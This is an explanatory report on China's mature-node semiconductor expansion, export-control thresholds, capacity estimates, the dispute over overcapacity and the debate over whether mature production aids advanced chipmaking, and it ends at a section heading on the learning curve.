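# China's mature-node chip expansion and its effect on advanced-node capability

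## Mature and advanced chip processes, and where export controls draw the line

China's mature-node chip expansion is the rapid growth of Chinese factories that make semiconductors on older processes, of 28 nanometres (nm) and above. *Thin Ice*, a report by the US research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that these factories accounted for around 31% of the world's output of such chips by the end of 2023. Over the same period, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted the sale to China of equipment for newer processes, which produce the processors in smartphones and artificial intelligence (AI) data centres. Analysts disagree about how the two developments affect each other. Some see the older factories as a step towards making advanced chips, while others see them as a separate business or as a competitor for the same money and engineers.

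### Wafers, fabs and nodes

Chips are made on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Most modern chip factories, called fabs, use wafers 12 inches (300mm) across, while many older ones still use 8-inch wafers. Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, most of them part of a repeated cycle in which one machine deposits a film of material, another prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), and a third etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into hundreds or thousands of chips.

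Some companies design and make their own chips, while a foundry makes chips that other companies design. Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest foundry. China's largest is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), followed by Hua Hong.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology, with a fixed set of steps, materials and layout rules that every customer of the production line designs to. Engineers name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser process. Until the 1990s the number matched a measurable feature of the chip, usually the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off. After that, manufacturers kept cutting the number by about 30% per generation, since a 30% cut in length and width doubles the number of transistors in a given area, but the real features shrank at a different rate,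 and much of the later gain in density came from changes to the transistor's shape. On a typical 7nm process, neighbouring gates are more than 50nm apart. Companies also choose their own labels, so Intel's 10nm process was about as dense as TSMC's 7nm.

An export rule that uses a nanometre figure relies on a trade name. American officials have partly addressed this problem by also specifying the shape of the transistor.

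Chips from mature processes are used where transistor density matters little. Power management chips regulate voltage and must withstand currents that would destroy a very small transistor. Microcontrollers are simple, self-contained computers that run a washing machine or a car's windows. Display drivers set the brightness of each pixel on a screen, and sensors turn light, pressure or motion into an electrical signal. Rhodium Group describes a range from specialised microcontrollers at 28nm to off-the-shelf power components at 350nm, and notes that almost every electronic device needs some of these chips, including devices built around an advanced processor. During the pandemic, a shortage of one cheap chip could stop a car assembly line.

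### Why the boundary sits at 28nm

The industry calls 28nm the "forever node" because it is cheap and, according to Rhodium Group, good enough for many automotive and industrial uses. It is also roughly the last generation that a fab can make with flat transistors and little repeated patterning.

The patterning limit comes from optics. The smallest half-pitch a lithography machine (a scanner) can print in one exposure, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is

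half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (how wide a cone of light the lens can focus) and k₁ is a factor that engineers can push down towards 0.25 but no further. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193nm and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. This is DUV immersion lithography. The formula then gives 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36nm, so that lines cannot repeat more closely than every 72nm or so, and in practice fabs stop nearer 80nm. The tightest wiring on a typical 28nm process repeats about every 90nm, which one exposure can manage. At 20nm the figure is about 64nm, and at 7nm about 40nm.

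A fab can go below the limit with the same scanner by splitting one dense layer into several patterning steps, which is called multi-patterning. This takes more machine time, and any misalignment between the steps can ruin chips. SMIC has pushed its older equipment to quadruple patterning, which has lowered its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, according to Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026). The alternative is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV scanners, and it has never shipped one to China.

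Transistor design changed at nearly the same point. In a planar transistor, current runs along a flat channel with the gate on top. As gates shrank, current leaked through the channel even when the transistor was off. By 16/14nm, nearly all manufacturers had moved to the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. A chipmaker moving from 28nm to 14nm therefore has to learn to make fins as well as to split patterns across multiple exposures.

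### Two legal lines, and the gap between them

US law contains two thresholds that commentators often confuse. The first comes from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chipmaking in the United States. Companies that take the money accept limits on what they may build in China. These limits are looser for legacy chips, so the Commerce Department had to define "legacy chip", which it did in NIST's rule *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (September 2023).

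The definition in eCFR's *Legacy semiconductor*, as of June 2026, covers digital or analogue logic of the "28-nanometer generation or older", which it defines as a planar transistor with a gate at least 28nm long. It excludes FinFETs and later designs. It also excludes chips that use advanced three-dimensional packaging and any chip on a separate list of those critical to national security, whatever their node. The definition could change, because the Secretary of Commerce has had to reassess it periodically since August 2024, according to the industry association SEMI.

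Export rules target advanced logic chips, which the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes as those made at the 16/14nm node or below, or those with non-planar transistors. Tom's Hardware gives the corresponding thresholds for the two main kinds of memory, DRAM (a computer's working memory) and NAND flash (its storage).

| Type of chip | Legacy under the CHIPS Act rule | Advanced under the export rules |
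|---|---|---|
| Logic | 28nm or older, planar | 16/14nm or below, or any non-planar transistor |
| DRAM | Half-pitch above 18nm | Below 18nm |
| NAND flash | Fewer than 128 layers | 128 layers or more |

The legacy threshold for subsidised companies and the advanced threshold for exporters nearly meet in memory, but they leave a gap in logic. Planar logic processes at 22nm and 20nm fall in that gap and count as neither legacy nor advanced. Several foundries sell a 22nm process that is a modest shrink of their 28nm one, and Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai offers both. Intel's 22nm process, however, counts as advanced because it uses FinFETs. In the debate over China, "mature" and "legacy" normally refer to 28nm and above, and "advanced" to logic at 16/14nm and below.

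The CHIPS Act threshold applies to firms that accept American subsidies, and the export-control threshold applies to sellers of machines, parts, software and services. Neither prohibits a Chinese company from making any type of chip. Chipmaking machines also don't divide cleanly at either threshold. Rhodium Group describes US officials trying to police "a blurry divide" between tools for advanced chips and tools for mature ones, and most of the rule changes since 2020 have been attempts to deal with this problem.

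### The controls from 2020 to 2026

On 18 December 2020 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added SMIC to its Entity List, which bars anyone from shipping goods under US export jurisdiction to a listed company without a licence. The notice in the Federal Register (2020) cited evidence of dealings between SMIC and the Chinese military industry. Most companies added that day faced a presumption of denial on all licence applications. For SMIC, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the presumption applied only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV equipment, and officials would judge all other applications case by case.

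A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC was then producing mainly at older nodes and would need an American tool to reach 10nm. The official called the listing a "forward-looking technology redline" (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). Its reach depended largely on the word "uniquely", because a machine that is useful at both 28nm and 7nm is not uniquely required at 7nm. SMIC later used DUV scanners to make 7nm smartphone processors for the Chinese electronics company Huawei.

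On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls from one company to all of China, and moved the threshold from 10nm to 16/14nm. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the Bureau's rule revising these controls a year later, describes two parts. The first restricted advanced computing chips and supercomputers. The second restricted equipment essential to making advanced-node chips and added end-use controls, which require a licence for items that would not otherwise need one if they will be used to develop or produce advanced chips or chipmaking equipment. An exporter may therefore be free to ship an etching machine to a 28nm line but not to a 14nm line in the next building.

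Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the important toolmakers outside the United States, followed with their own export controls in 2023. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July. The Dutch government began requiring them for ASML's newer immersion scanners in September, and extended the requirement to two older models a year later.

The American revision of October 2023 took effect on 17 November. It widened the list of controlled machines and formally defined "advanced-node integrated circuits". For one class of immersion scanner bound for advanced production, it also lowered to zero the threshold of American content that brings a foreign-made machine under US jurisdiction. The Bureau published its replies to 43 sets of comments with the rule, and two of the comments directly concerned mature fabs. One objected that a control on machines that fill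 tiny holes with cobalt or tungsten covered tools that are used for mature chips and sold by non-American makers. Another warned that Chinese foundries could buy equipment and then resell part or all of a production line to a military supplier. The Bureau conceded that transfers inside China were "a concern", but answered that they already need a licence and that equipment companies usually have their own staff on site. This offers some reassurance about the resale of machines, but less about a fab that keeps its machines and changes what it makes with them.

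In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls further with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The measure added new equipment controls and two foreign direct product rules, which extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. A companion rule added 140 entities to the Entity List and modified 14 existing entries, all of them involved in advanced-node production, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

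In 2026 the US government tightened some chip export controls and held back others. In April the Commerce Department ordered at least a handful of equipment companies, reportedly including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong plants. It did so through "is-informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on the recipient immediately and without a published rule. One of the plants was Fab 6, for which the company's website advertises 28nm and 22nm processes but not 7nm. According to the Reuters report in The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*, research on a 7nm process had begun there in 2025, with a planned initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. By June, however, the government was holding back Entity List additions that it had prepared the year before for more than 100 companies,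 including the memory maker CXMT, according to a Reuters report relayed in TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026).

### What a mature fab may still buy

The controls still allow a Chinese fab that makes only mature chips to buy DUV scanners, including immersion models for which ASML obtains a Dutch licence, and much of the ordinary etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection equipment that American, Japanese and European companies sell. Companies on the Entity List, including SMIC, need a US licence even for items that others can import freely, but officials can grant one for SMIC's mature lines. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that ASML still sells immersion scanners in China and services those it has already installed. Chinese customers provide about one-fifth of ASML's revenue. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, told Electronics360 that large Chinese purchases from foreign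 toolmakers over the past five years were partly a stockpile against further restrictions.

A bill before the US Congress would end much of this trade. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, introduced on 2 April 2026, would prohibit the sale of every DUV immersion scanner to China "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics" (overlay is how precisely a scanner aligns one layer with another). According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, the bill's sponsor, this covers tools for "advanced and legacy chips". Only existing foreign-owned fabs in China could still receive these scanners.

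The bill would also treat every plant run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and the flash memory maker YMTC as a covered facility, whatever it makes, and ban servicing there, including software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days, before the United States claimed jurisdiction over their companies' exports. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes this matching of Dutch and Japanese rules to American ones as the most important part of the bill.

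A House committee advanced the bill on 22 April, softening its treatment of one type of etching tool but keeping the immersion ban. By July there was a move to add three export control measures on China to the annual defence bill, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), and the MATCH Act was later attached to it. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and the Dutch government has lobbied hard against the proposal. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the text too broad and expected it might slip to the following year. For now, the line remains at 16/14nm, and individual letters are used to deal with fabs that seem to be crossing it.

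### Four routes from mature to advanced

Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers who support the MATCH Act say Chinese companies could acquire equipment for older plants and later move it to advanced ones. This is one of four ways mature production might help China make advanced chips, and it depends on how much foreign equipment can be used in either kind of fab. Second, volume production at 28nm and above may give companies and their engineers experience and skills that they can use at 14nm and 7nm. Third, mature fabs may help Chinese toolmakers, who need somewhere to install their machines and find and fix the faults. Fourth, mature chips may bring in profits or state funding that a company can spend on advanced lines.

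## How much mature capacity China has built, and why

Fabs in China make roughly a third of the world's mature chips, up from 17% in 2015 by Rhodium Group's count. Much of the rise came within a few years. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites figures from the research firm IC Insights that put China's share of the 28nm to 65nm market at 18% in 2020 and 31.5% in 2023. World mature capacity grew by 41.6% over the same three years, and more than half of that growth was in China. If the share and growth figures cover the same fabs, China accounted for nearly two-thirds of the growth. For every 100 units of world capacity in 2020, there were about 142 in 2023, and China's part rose from 18 to about 45, which is 27 of the 42 new units.

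China has continued to add mature capacity faster than anyone else. In October 2024, TrendForce expected foundries to expand their mature capacity by 6% in 2025, mostly in China (Taipei Times, 2024). TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs*, from May 2026, attributes nearly 70% of the current growth in 12-inch mature capacity to Chinese foundries. In late 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* projected a lower share for China, almost half of new mature capacity over the next three to five years, but that figure covers every kind of mature fab.

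### Why the estimates differ

Published figures for China's share in 2023 or 2024 run from 21% to 34%, mostly because they measure different things. Many mature chips come from companies that manufacture their own designs, such as Texas Instruments, and a count of foundries excludes them. TrendForce's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* (2023) covers only foundries but includes every node, and gives Taiwan 46% and China 26%. TrendForce figures from two months earlier, relayed by TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023), cover only mature processes and give China 29%. China has a larger share of the mature count because it has so little advanced capacity.

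China's estimated share also depends on which nodes are counted. Ebrahimi (2024), in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a memo for the French think tank IFRI, gives Chinese firms 27% of production at 28–65nm and 20% at 90–180nm. Liang and Li, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027*, forecast China's share of 28nm foundry capacity but don't give a current figure.

Weaknesses in the underlying data can also skew counts of capacity by node. Rhodium Group's *Running on Ice* (2023) warns that SEMI, whose database many analysts use, records only the most advanced node for each fab, although one fab often runs several processes. According to the OECD, the same fab can appear as a 40nm plant in SEMI's data and as a mixture of 40, 65, 90 and 130nm in data from the research firm TechInsights. A plant that mostly runs 90nm wafers may therefore inflate the total for 40nm. SEMI's method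 tends to overcount the fabs nearest to 28nm, which matter most for studying the link to advanced chips.

Some of the fabs in China are foreign-owned, including plants run by TSMC, Samsung and Texas Instruments. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts these separately from Chinese-owned foundries. Its survey of American manufacturers found that products worth 66% of their sales probably contained at least one chip from a Chinese-owned foundry. The figure rose to 84% when the Bureau included foreign-owned fabs in China. The consultancy Yole Group estimated that mainland China had 21% of world foundry capacity in 2024, much of it foreign-owned or open to outside customers, according to the industry site SemiWiki. Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030* reports a forecast of 30% by 2030. The Chinese-owned share is more relevant to whether mature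 production helps China make advanced chips, although engineers do change employers.

Even counts with a similar scope differ. For 2023, TrendForce's October figures put China at 29% of mature capacity and Taiwan at 49%, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Encircling the West* puts them at 34% and 43%.

| Estimate | What it covers | China's share | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | Mature chip production | 31% (end of 2023) | |
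| IC Insights, in Congressional Research Service | 28–65nm | 31.5% (2023) | |
| TrendForce, in TechPowerUp | Mature capacity | 29% (2023) | 33% by 2027 |
| Jamestown Foundation | Mature capacity | 34% (2023) | 47% by 2027 |
| TrendForce, in Congressional Research Service | Mature chip production | 34% (2024) | |
| TrendForce | Foundries, all nodes | 26% (2023) | |
| Yole, in SemiWiki | Foundries in mainland China, all nodes | 21% (2024) | 30% by 2030 |
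| Liang and Li | Foundries, 28nm only | | 31% by 2027 |

TrendForce forecast that China would have 33% of mature-node capacity in 2027, but its later figures put China's share above that in 2024. Part of the difference may be that the forecast measured capacity and the later figure measured production. In May 2026, DIGITIMES's *China's semiconductor godfather warns against 2nm fixation* cited a more recent estimate from Chinese media that China was only approaching 30% of mature foundry capacity. The evidence supports little more precision than a range of 30% to 35%.

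Forecasts vary even more. The highest add up announced projects. Using this method, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) projected in December 2024 that China would have about half of the world's capacity for mature logic chips by 2029. The Congressional Research Service, using data from the research firm IDC, puts China's share of mature chips at just over 38% in 2030. Companies delay or cancel announced fabs when the market weakens, so totals of announced projects are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction.

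### The main projects, and SMIC's record

SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip lead the expansion. SMIC signed agreements with local authorities for its four large 12-inch projects, in Beijing (July 2020), Shenzhen (March 2021), the Lingang district of Shanghai (September 2021) and Tianjin (August 2022). According to a post on the SemiWiki forum, the Beijing site should eventually process 100,000 wafers a month, and Hua Hong aims to reach 83,000 a month by 2027 at its second 12-inch fab in Wuxi, which makes automotive chips. Hua Hong has also taken over a plant in Chengdu that once belonged to the American foundry GlobalFoundries, and hopes to make 30,000 wafers a month there.

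Nexchip has mainly made cheaper display drivers and image sensors. In March 2026 it finished developing its first 28nm logic process, according to TrendForce's *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry* (2026). It also plans a fab for 55,000 wafers a month at 40nm and 28nm. Silan, which manufactures its own designs, plans a 12-inch line in Xiamen for high-end analogue chips. Most of China's 12-inch fabs make logic or memory, and analogue capacity is short.

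SMIC publishes the most detailed operating record. It reports capacity in 8-inch equivalents, counting each 12-inch wafer as 2.25 wafers because it has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. At the end of 2020, SMIC could process about 520,000 of these a month. By the third quarter of 2025, capacity had reached 1.02 million, according to *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*. A year later it was 1.117 million, the Chinese news site iFeng reports in *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026). That is more than twice the 2020 level and equals nearly 500,000 12-inch wafers a month.

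SMIC has also kept most of this capacity busy. Its utilisation, or wafer output as a share of capacity, was 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8% a year earlier. Hua Hong's reached nearly 103% in the second quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Utilisation can exceed 100% because a foundry's capacity is an estimate.

SMIC's totals include its lines at 14nm and below, and Ebrahimi points out that SMIC does not break down sales by node in its accounts. The totals are therefore a good guide to SMIC's growth but an imperfect measure of mature capacity.

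### What drove the expansion

A popular explanation in both Washington and Beijing is that export controls closed the route to advanced chips, so Chinese companies invested in mature ones. The timing offers some support. In November 2022, a month after the United States extended its controls to all of China, SMIC raised its spending plan for the year from $5 billion to $6.6 billion (Reuters, *SMIC reports 35% rise in Q3 revenue, lifts capital expenditure plan*, 2022). In its testimony *China's Acts, Policies, and Practices Related to Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2025), the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington policy group, described China as "doubling down" on mature chips while the United States and its allies concentrated on advanced ones. The group expected China to install three times as much mature capacity in 2024–27 as any other country.

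But the plans are older than the controls. In 2014 the Chinese government set out to build a complete domestic chip industry, and it aims to meet 80% of Chinese demand with domestic production by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service. The first phase of the Big Fund, China's state-backed investment fund for chips, raised 139 billion yuan (about $20 billion) and began investing that September. Ebrahimi calculates that 67% of the money went to manufacturing. Chinese policy also classes 28nm as an advanced technology to be encouraged, so in 2019 Beijing would have seen a 28nm fab as a goal in its own right rather than a fallback.

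The pandemic shortage then gave companies a commercial reason to build. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020, demand for cars recovered within months, and the production lines for automotive chips were slow to restart. The shortage is central to *Why China Is Winning the Chip War Against the U.S*, an essay by He Pengyu, a postdoctoral researcher at Peking University, with an introduction by Kyle Chan of Princeton. By He Pengyu's account, Chinese firms took advantage of the gap in supply, and China's chip production rose by nearly 40% in 2021 alone, before the U.S. export controls of October 2022.

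Local governments added to the expansion by competing to host fabs, which bring jobs and prestige, and often contributing land and capital. Zhang Rujing, the founder of SMIC, warned in 2026 that many second- and third-tier cities were copying one another's plans for large fabs without the money, staff or suppliers to sustain them. An industry executive quoted in *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts China's mature fabs into three groups: unproductive or mothballed, small and inefficient, and globally competitive. Rivalry between cities would be expected to produce idle fabs, but neither source estimates how much capacity they represent. This rivalry probably explains the waste better than it explains the growth of SMIC or Hua Hong, whose lines are full.

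Customers have also moved orders to China. Cost is the main reason for American chip suppliers. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's survey, they gave cost-related reasons for 54% of the products for which they had chosen a foundry. They said no other foundry was available for 31% of the chips that Chinese foundries made for them, and one supplier wrote that "no other region is growing mature node capacity like China". Foreign companies also want to protect their sales in China. The European chipmaker STMicroelectronics arranged for Hua Hong to make its 40nm microcontrollers there, and its chief executive said that Chinese rivals would otherwise dominate the Chinese market.

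Chinese buyers matter more. They accounted for 47% of SMIC's revenue in 2017, about 80% in 2023 and 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026. The export controls seem to have had a strong indirect effect on this demand, because Chinese companies buy domestic mature chips for fear that American ones will be restricted next. A Chinese appliance maker can still buy American microcontrollers, but it has seen the US cut off Huawei and SMIC. In late 2024, four Chinese industry associations publicly called American chips unreliable and urged their members to be careful about buying them.

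### What China would have built without the controls

Most of China's current mature-node capacity would probably exist even without the export controls. SMIC had signed all four of its large projects before October 2022. A new fab usually takes two years or more to reach volume production, so the jump in China's share between 2020 and 2023 must have come largely from earlier decisions. The case is even clearer for Nexchip, which finished its first 28nm process in 2026 and so had no 14nm business for the controls to divert it from. The same is true of Silan's analogue line.

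The argument that export controls had a larger effect on SMIC's mature-node investment depends on the December 2020 Entity List decision, which restricted the company's access to equipment for 10nm and below. Three of SMIC's four mature-node projects came after that decision. With free access to equipment, SMIC might have spent some of the money for those projects on 14nm and 7nm lines instead. But it would still have needed customers for those lines, and its Beijing project, also for 28nm and above, came before the decision.

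The controls probably did more to sustain the expansion through the slump that followed. Chip demand fell in the second half of 2022. SMIC's reported utilisation fell five points in the third quarter, to 92.1%, and was down to 68% by early 2023. An ordinary company would have cut its building plans, but Chinese foundries kept expanding. By He Pengyu's figures, the country's capacity grew by 12% in 2023, more than twice the world average. State support would have cushioned the slump in any case, but the controls gave officials and customers a reason to treat domestic supply as a matter of security.

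The controls may also have changed who owns the fabs. Around 2020, TSMC, Samsung and the Taiwanese foundry UMC were all planning to build or expand mature capacity in China. Without the controls, they might have owned more of the new capacity there. A reasonable guess is that China would have built a similar number of mature fabs somewhat later, that foreign companies would have owned a larger share, and that domestic customers would have been less loyal.

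### The dispute over overcapacity

Because Chinese foundries kept building in a weak market, Western governments began to worry about a glut. In November 2024 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, also described "significant overcapacity", saying that utilisation across the industry was around 70%, when 85% would be ideal. Evertiq reported that he did not expect much improvement and that SMIC was not discussing any new projects. TrendForce forecast that utilisation would recover only to a little above 75% in 2025 and that pressure on prices would last all year.

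It is less certain how much Chinese foundries undercut their competitors. The best evidence comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which asked companies for prices on wafers they could buy both inside and outside China. The Chinese-owned foundry was cheaper for 72% of the wafers, and its median price was 10% lower. An executive told CSIS that some Chinese chips sold for up to 30% less than Western ones. The Jamestown Foundation, drawing partly on Chinese media, reports discounts of 20–40% on several types of chip and says SMIC sold 28nm products at 60% of the market price. These larger figures may be accurate for particular products, but they do not establish the typical discount.

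In *China's IC Market Flooding*, a note for TechInsights, Hutcheson argues that China's expansion is cause for alarm. China has enough capacity to supply almost 100% of world demand for mature chips, Hutcheson argues, while utilisation worldwide is well below 80%. This has led to falling prices, little or no profit, and bankruptcies in China. Hutcheson compares this with the 1980s, when subsidised Japanese memory makers wiped out most American and European production, and notes that falling prices later ruined the Japanese companies too. The note also contrasts a fall of more than 10% in average chip prices in China in 2024 with a rise of over 50% elsewhere. This comparison is weak evidence about mature chips, because the average price of all chips rises when customers buy more AI processors, which are sold mainly outside China.

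Ebrahimi argued in October 2024 that fears of Chinese foundries flooding Western markets were "unfounded", because they sell mostly at home, where demand from cars and connected devices is growing. But Ebrahimi expected Western chipmakers to lose sales in China and try to sell the same chips elsewhere, which might push down world prices. Ebrahimi also found that 17 large Chinese chipmakers spent 12% of their revenue on research in 2023, against a global foundry average of 7%, and comparatively little on new capacity. In Ebrahimi's view, catching up technologically had taken priority over expansion.

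Ebrahimi's figure for capital spending is implausibly low. It puts the combined total for the 17 companies, including SMIC and Hua Hong, at $1.7 billion for 2023, yet SMIC alone had planned to spend almost four times as much in 2022. Without a believable figure for capital spending, the claim that Chinese firms favoured research over capacity has little support.

The argument about the home market is better, and Chinese customers account for a larger share of SMIC's sales than when Ebrahimi wrote. But the argument is incomplete, because chips sold in China can leave the country inside finished products. The head of a European chipmaker, quoted by CSIS, estimates that about half of what the company ships to China goes back to Western buyers this way. Chinese foundries can therefore take sales from Western chipmakers even if they sell all their chips within China.

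In a CSIS paper, Andreas Schumacher compared several such studies and found no consensus. Bernstein Research thought China would need about four more years to meet its own demand for mature logic chips if it kept spending at the 2023 rate. The historian Chris Miller found that a third of the world's fabs under construction, by wafer capacity, were in China. Schumacher estimates that measuring demand properly would require studying about 80 uses of chips and forecasting 10 to 15 years ahead. He recommends that governments worry less about overcapacity than about relying too heavily on one country.

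Utilisation rates alone can't settle the matter either. He Pengyu and Ebrahimi both treat high rates at Chinese foundries as evidence of real demand. Yet CSIS's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, which is generally sceptical of the overcapacity claim, suggests that governments should worry if a fab runs at 99–100% for two or three years without a global shortage. High utilisation is consistent with both readings because a foundry can fill its lines by cutting prices. DIGITIMES reported that SMIC's utilisation was 90.4% in the third quarter of 2024, when Zhao put the industry's at about 70%. Loyal Chinese customers or low prices could explain the gap. Utilisation is more informative alongside prices, because if both rise together, demand has outgrown supply.

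### How the market turned in 2026

Utilisation and prices both rose in 2026. AI servers need large numbers of power management chips and power transistors, and manufacturers make most of these on 8-inch wafers with old processes. TSMC and Samsung had been cutting their 8-inch capacity since the second half of 2025 to concentrate on advanced processes and packaging. Average utilisation at the 8-inch fabs of the ten largest foundries rose from about 80% in 2025 to 88% in the first half of 2026. TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026) reports that Chinese 8-inch fabs filled up first and foundry prices rose by 5–15% on average between the first and second quarters.

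The shortage spread to 12-inch lines partly because Taiwanese foundries moved capacity from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, which earn more. Customers who still needed display drivers and sensors went to Chinese foundries, leaving Nexchip with little spare capacity. TSMC also plans to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity over the next one to three years. By mid-year, prices for the scarcest 12-inch processes were starting to rise by 5–10%, and TrendForce expected further increases in 2027.

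SMIC's results reflect the change. iFeng calculates that its average revenue per 8-inch-equivalent wafer was about $1,008 in the third quarter, up 11% from a year earlier, although some of the increase came from a shift toward higher-priced products. Two years after complaining of overcapacity, Zhao relayed an industry view that a severe capacity shortage would begin in 2027 and last until at least the middle of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The recovery is uneven, however, and SMIC's managers still see weak demand for phone chips and cheaper consumer chips, and no basis for raising their prices, according to a broker's note (付 and 王, 2026, *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*).

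The flood that Hutcheson warned of had not arrived by late 2026, but the warnings were not necessarily baseless. AI demand on this scale was hard to foresee in 2024, and supply is tight partly because two of the largest foundries are leaving the market, mainly for more profitable work. Their departure makes the rest of the world more dependent on Chinese fabs, as Schumacher feared. The flood could still come around 2028 if AI demand eases just as Hua Hong's and Nexchip's new fabs reach full production.

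### The debate inside China

Chinese commentators argue more about whether mature chips deserve so much of the country's effort than about the effect on Western companies. He Pengyu's January 2025 essay in the *Beijing Cultural Review* is the fullest defence of the expansion. The Jamestown Foundation notes that He Pengyu is not a prominent figure in Chinese chip policy, but the essay was widely read online.

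He Pengyu argues that a latecomer can use mature chips as a "base" from which to move into advanced ones. The manufacturing process is only one part of a chip's technology, so designers can also improve a 28nm chip through its circuits, packaging and materials, and the huge market for such chips gives them many chances to try. The leading companies neglect this market because they have organised themselves around customers who will pay a high price for performance, so a latecomer that competes on cost and volume can build up abilities that the leaders lack.

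The main evidence is the history of Japan's chip industry. In the 1960s and 1970s, American chipmakers concentrated on mainframe computers, and Japanese calculator companies, unhappy with American chips, turned to domestic suppliers. Calculators run on batteries, so these suppliers adopted CMOS, a low-power type of circuit that most American companies considered risky. Price competition forced them to improve their yield. When they moved into memory chips in earnest, they could make better ones more cheaply, and as memory became denser, the low power consumption of CMOS became an advantage in memory too. By 1986, Japanese companies dominated the world memory market. He Pengyu blames their later decline on their shift from mass markets to extreme technical refinement, and on trade agreements with the United States that limited their ability to compete on price.

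China's situation only partly matches Japan's. Japanese firms could buy any equipment they needed, and the technology they had mastered for calculators was also what advanced memory required. Chinese foundries make 28nm chips with planar transistors, but 14nm and 7nm chips need FinFETs. Scale and discipline might still help, but Japan's experience doesn't show how much.

He Pengyu also rejects the charge of overcapacity, saying that the leading Chinese foundries kept their lines busy and their revenue growing through the price war of 2023. But the essay's examples come from 2024. SMIC's revenue fell in 2023, from over $7 billion to $6.3 billion, and its utilisation was far below 90% for most of that year. The essay argues that any excess capacity lies in older, less efficient fabs, and that competition should decide how far the expansion goes. It calls for China to keep developing advanced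 chips independently at the same time, in a "twin-track approach".

Zhang Rujing shares He Pengyu's high opinion of mature chips but draws a different conclusion. On a visit to Yangzhou, which DIGITIMES reported in May 2026, Zhang called it a misunderstanding to treat the chip industry as a race to 3nm and 2nm, since advanced nodes meet less than 20% of world demand. Zhang argued that chasing those nodes could trap Chinese companies in expensive competition with one another while they still lack EUV machines. Zhang would leave the chips for large AI data centres to state-backed companies and technology giants, and have smaller firms specialise in products such as 28nm microcontrollers with built-in flash memory or the chips that control motors in industrial robots.

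He Pengyu sees mature chips as a route to advanced ones and favors making more of them. Zhang sees them as a worthwhile business in their own right, but is wary of raising volume by building more large fabs in small cities. He Pengyu also counts China's supply of science and engineering graduates among its strengths, whereas Zhang says the industry is critically short of skilled people on the factory floor, where a fab's yield is determined, and has backed a new academy in Shanghai to train them.

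## How production experience lowers cost, and how much carries over between processes

In arguing for mature chips, He Pengyu assumes that a company gets better at making advanced chips by making mature ones in volume. Economists use the term "learning by doing" for the fall in production cost as a company gains experience. They agree that experience with one chip makes that chip cheaper to produce, but how much it helps on the next process is far less certain. Some studies find that making a unit on the old process provides no useful experience for the new one, and the highest well-supported estimate is that it provides about a third as much as making a unit on the new process.

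### The learning curve

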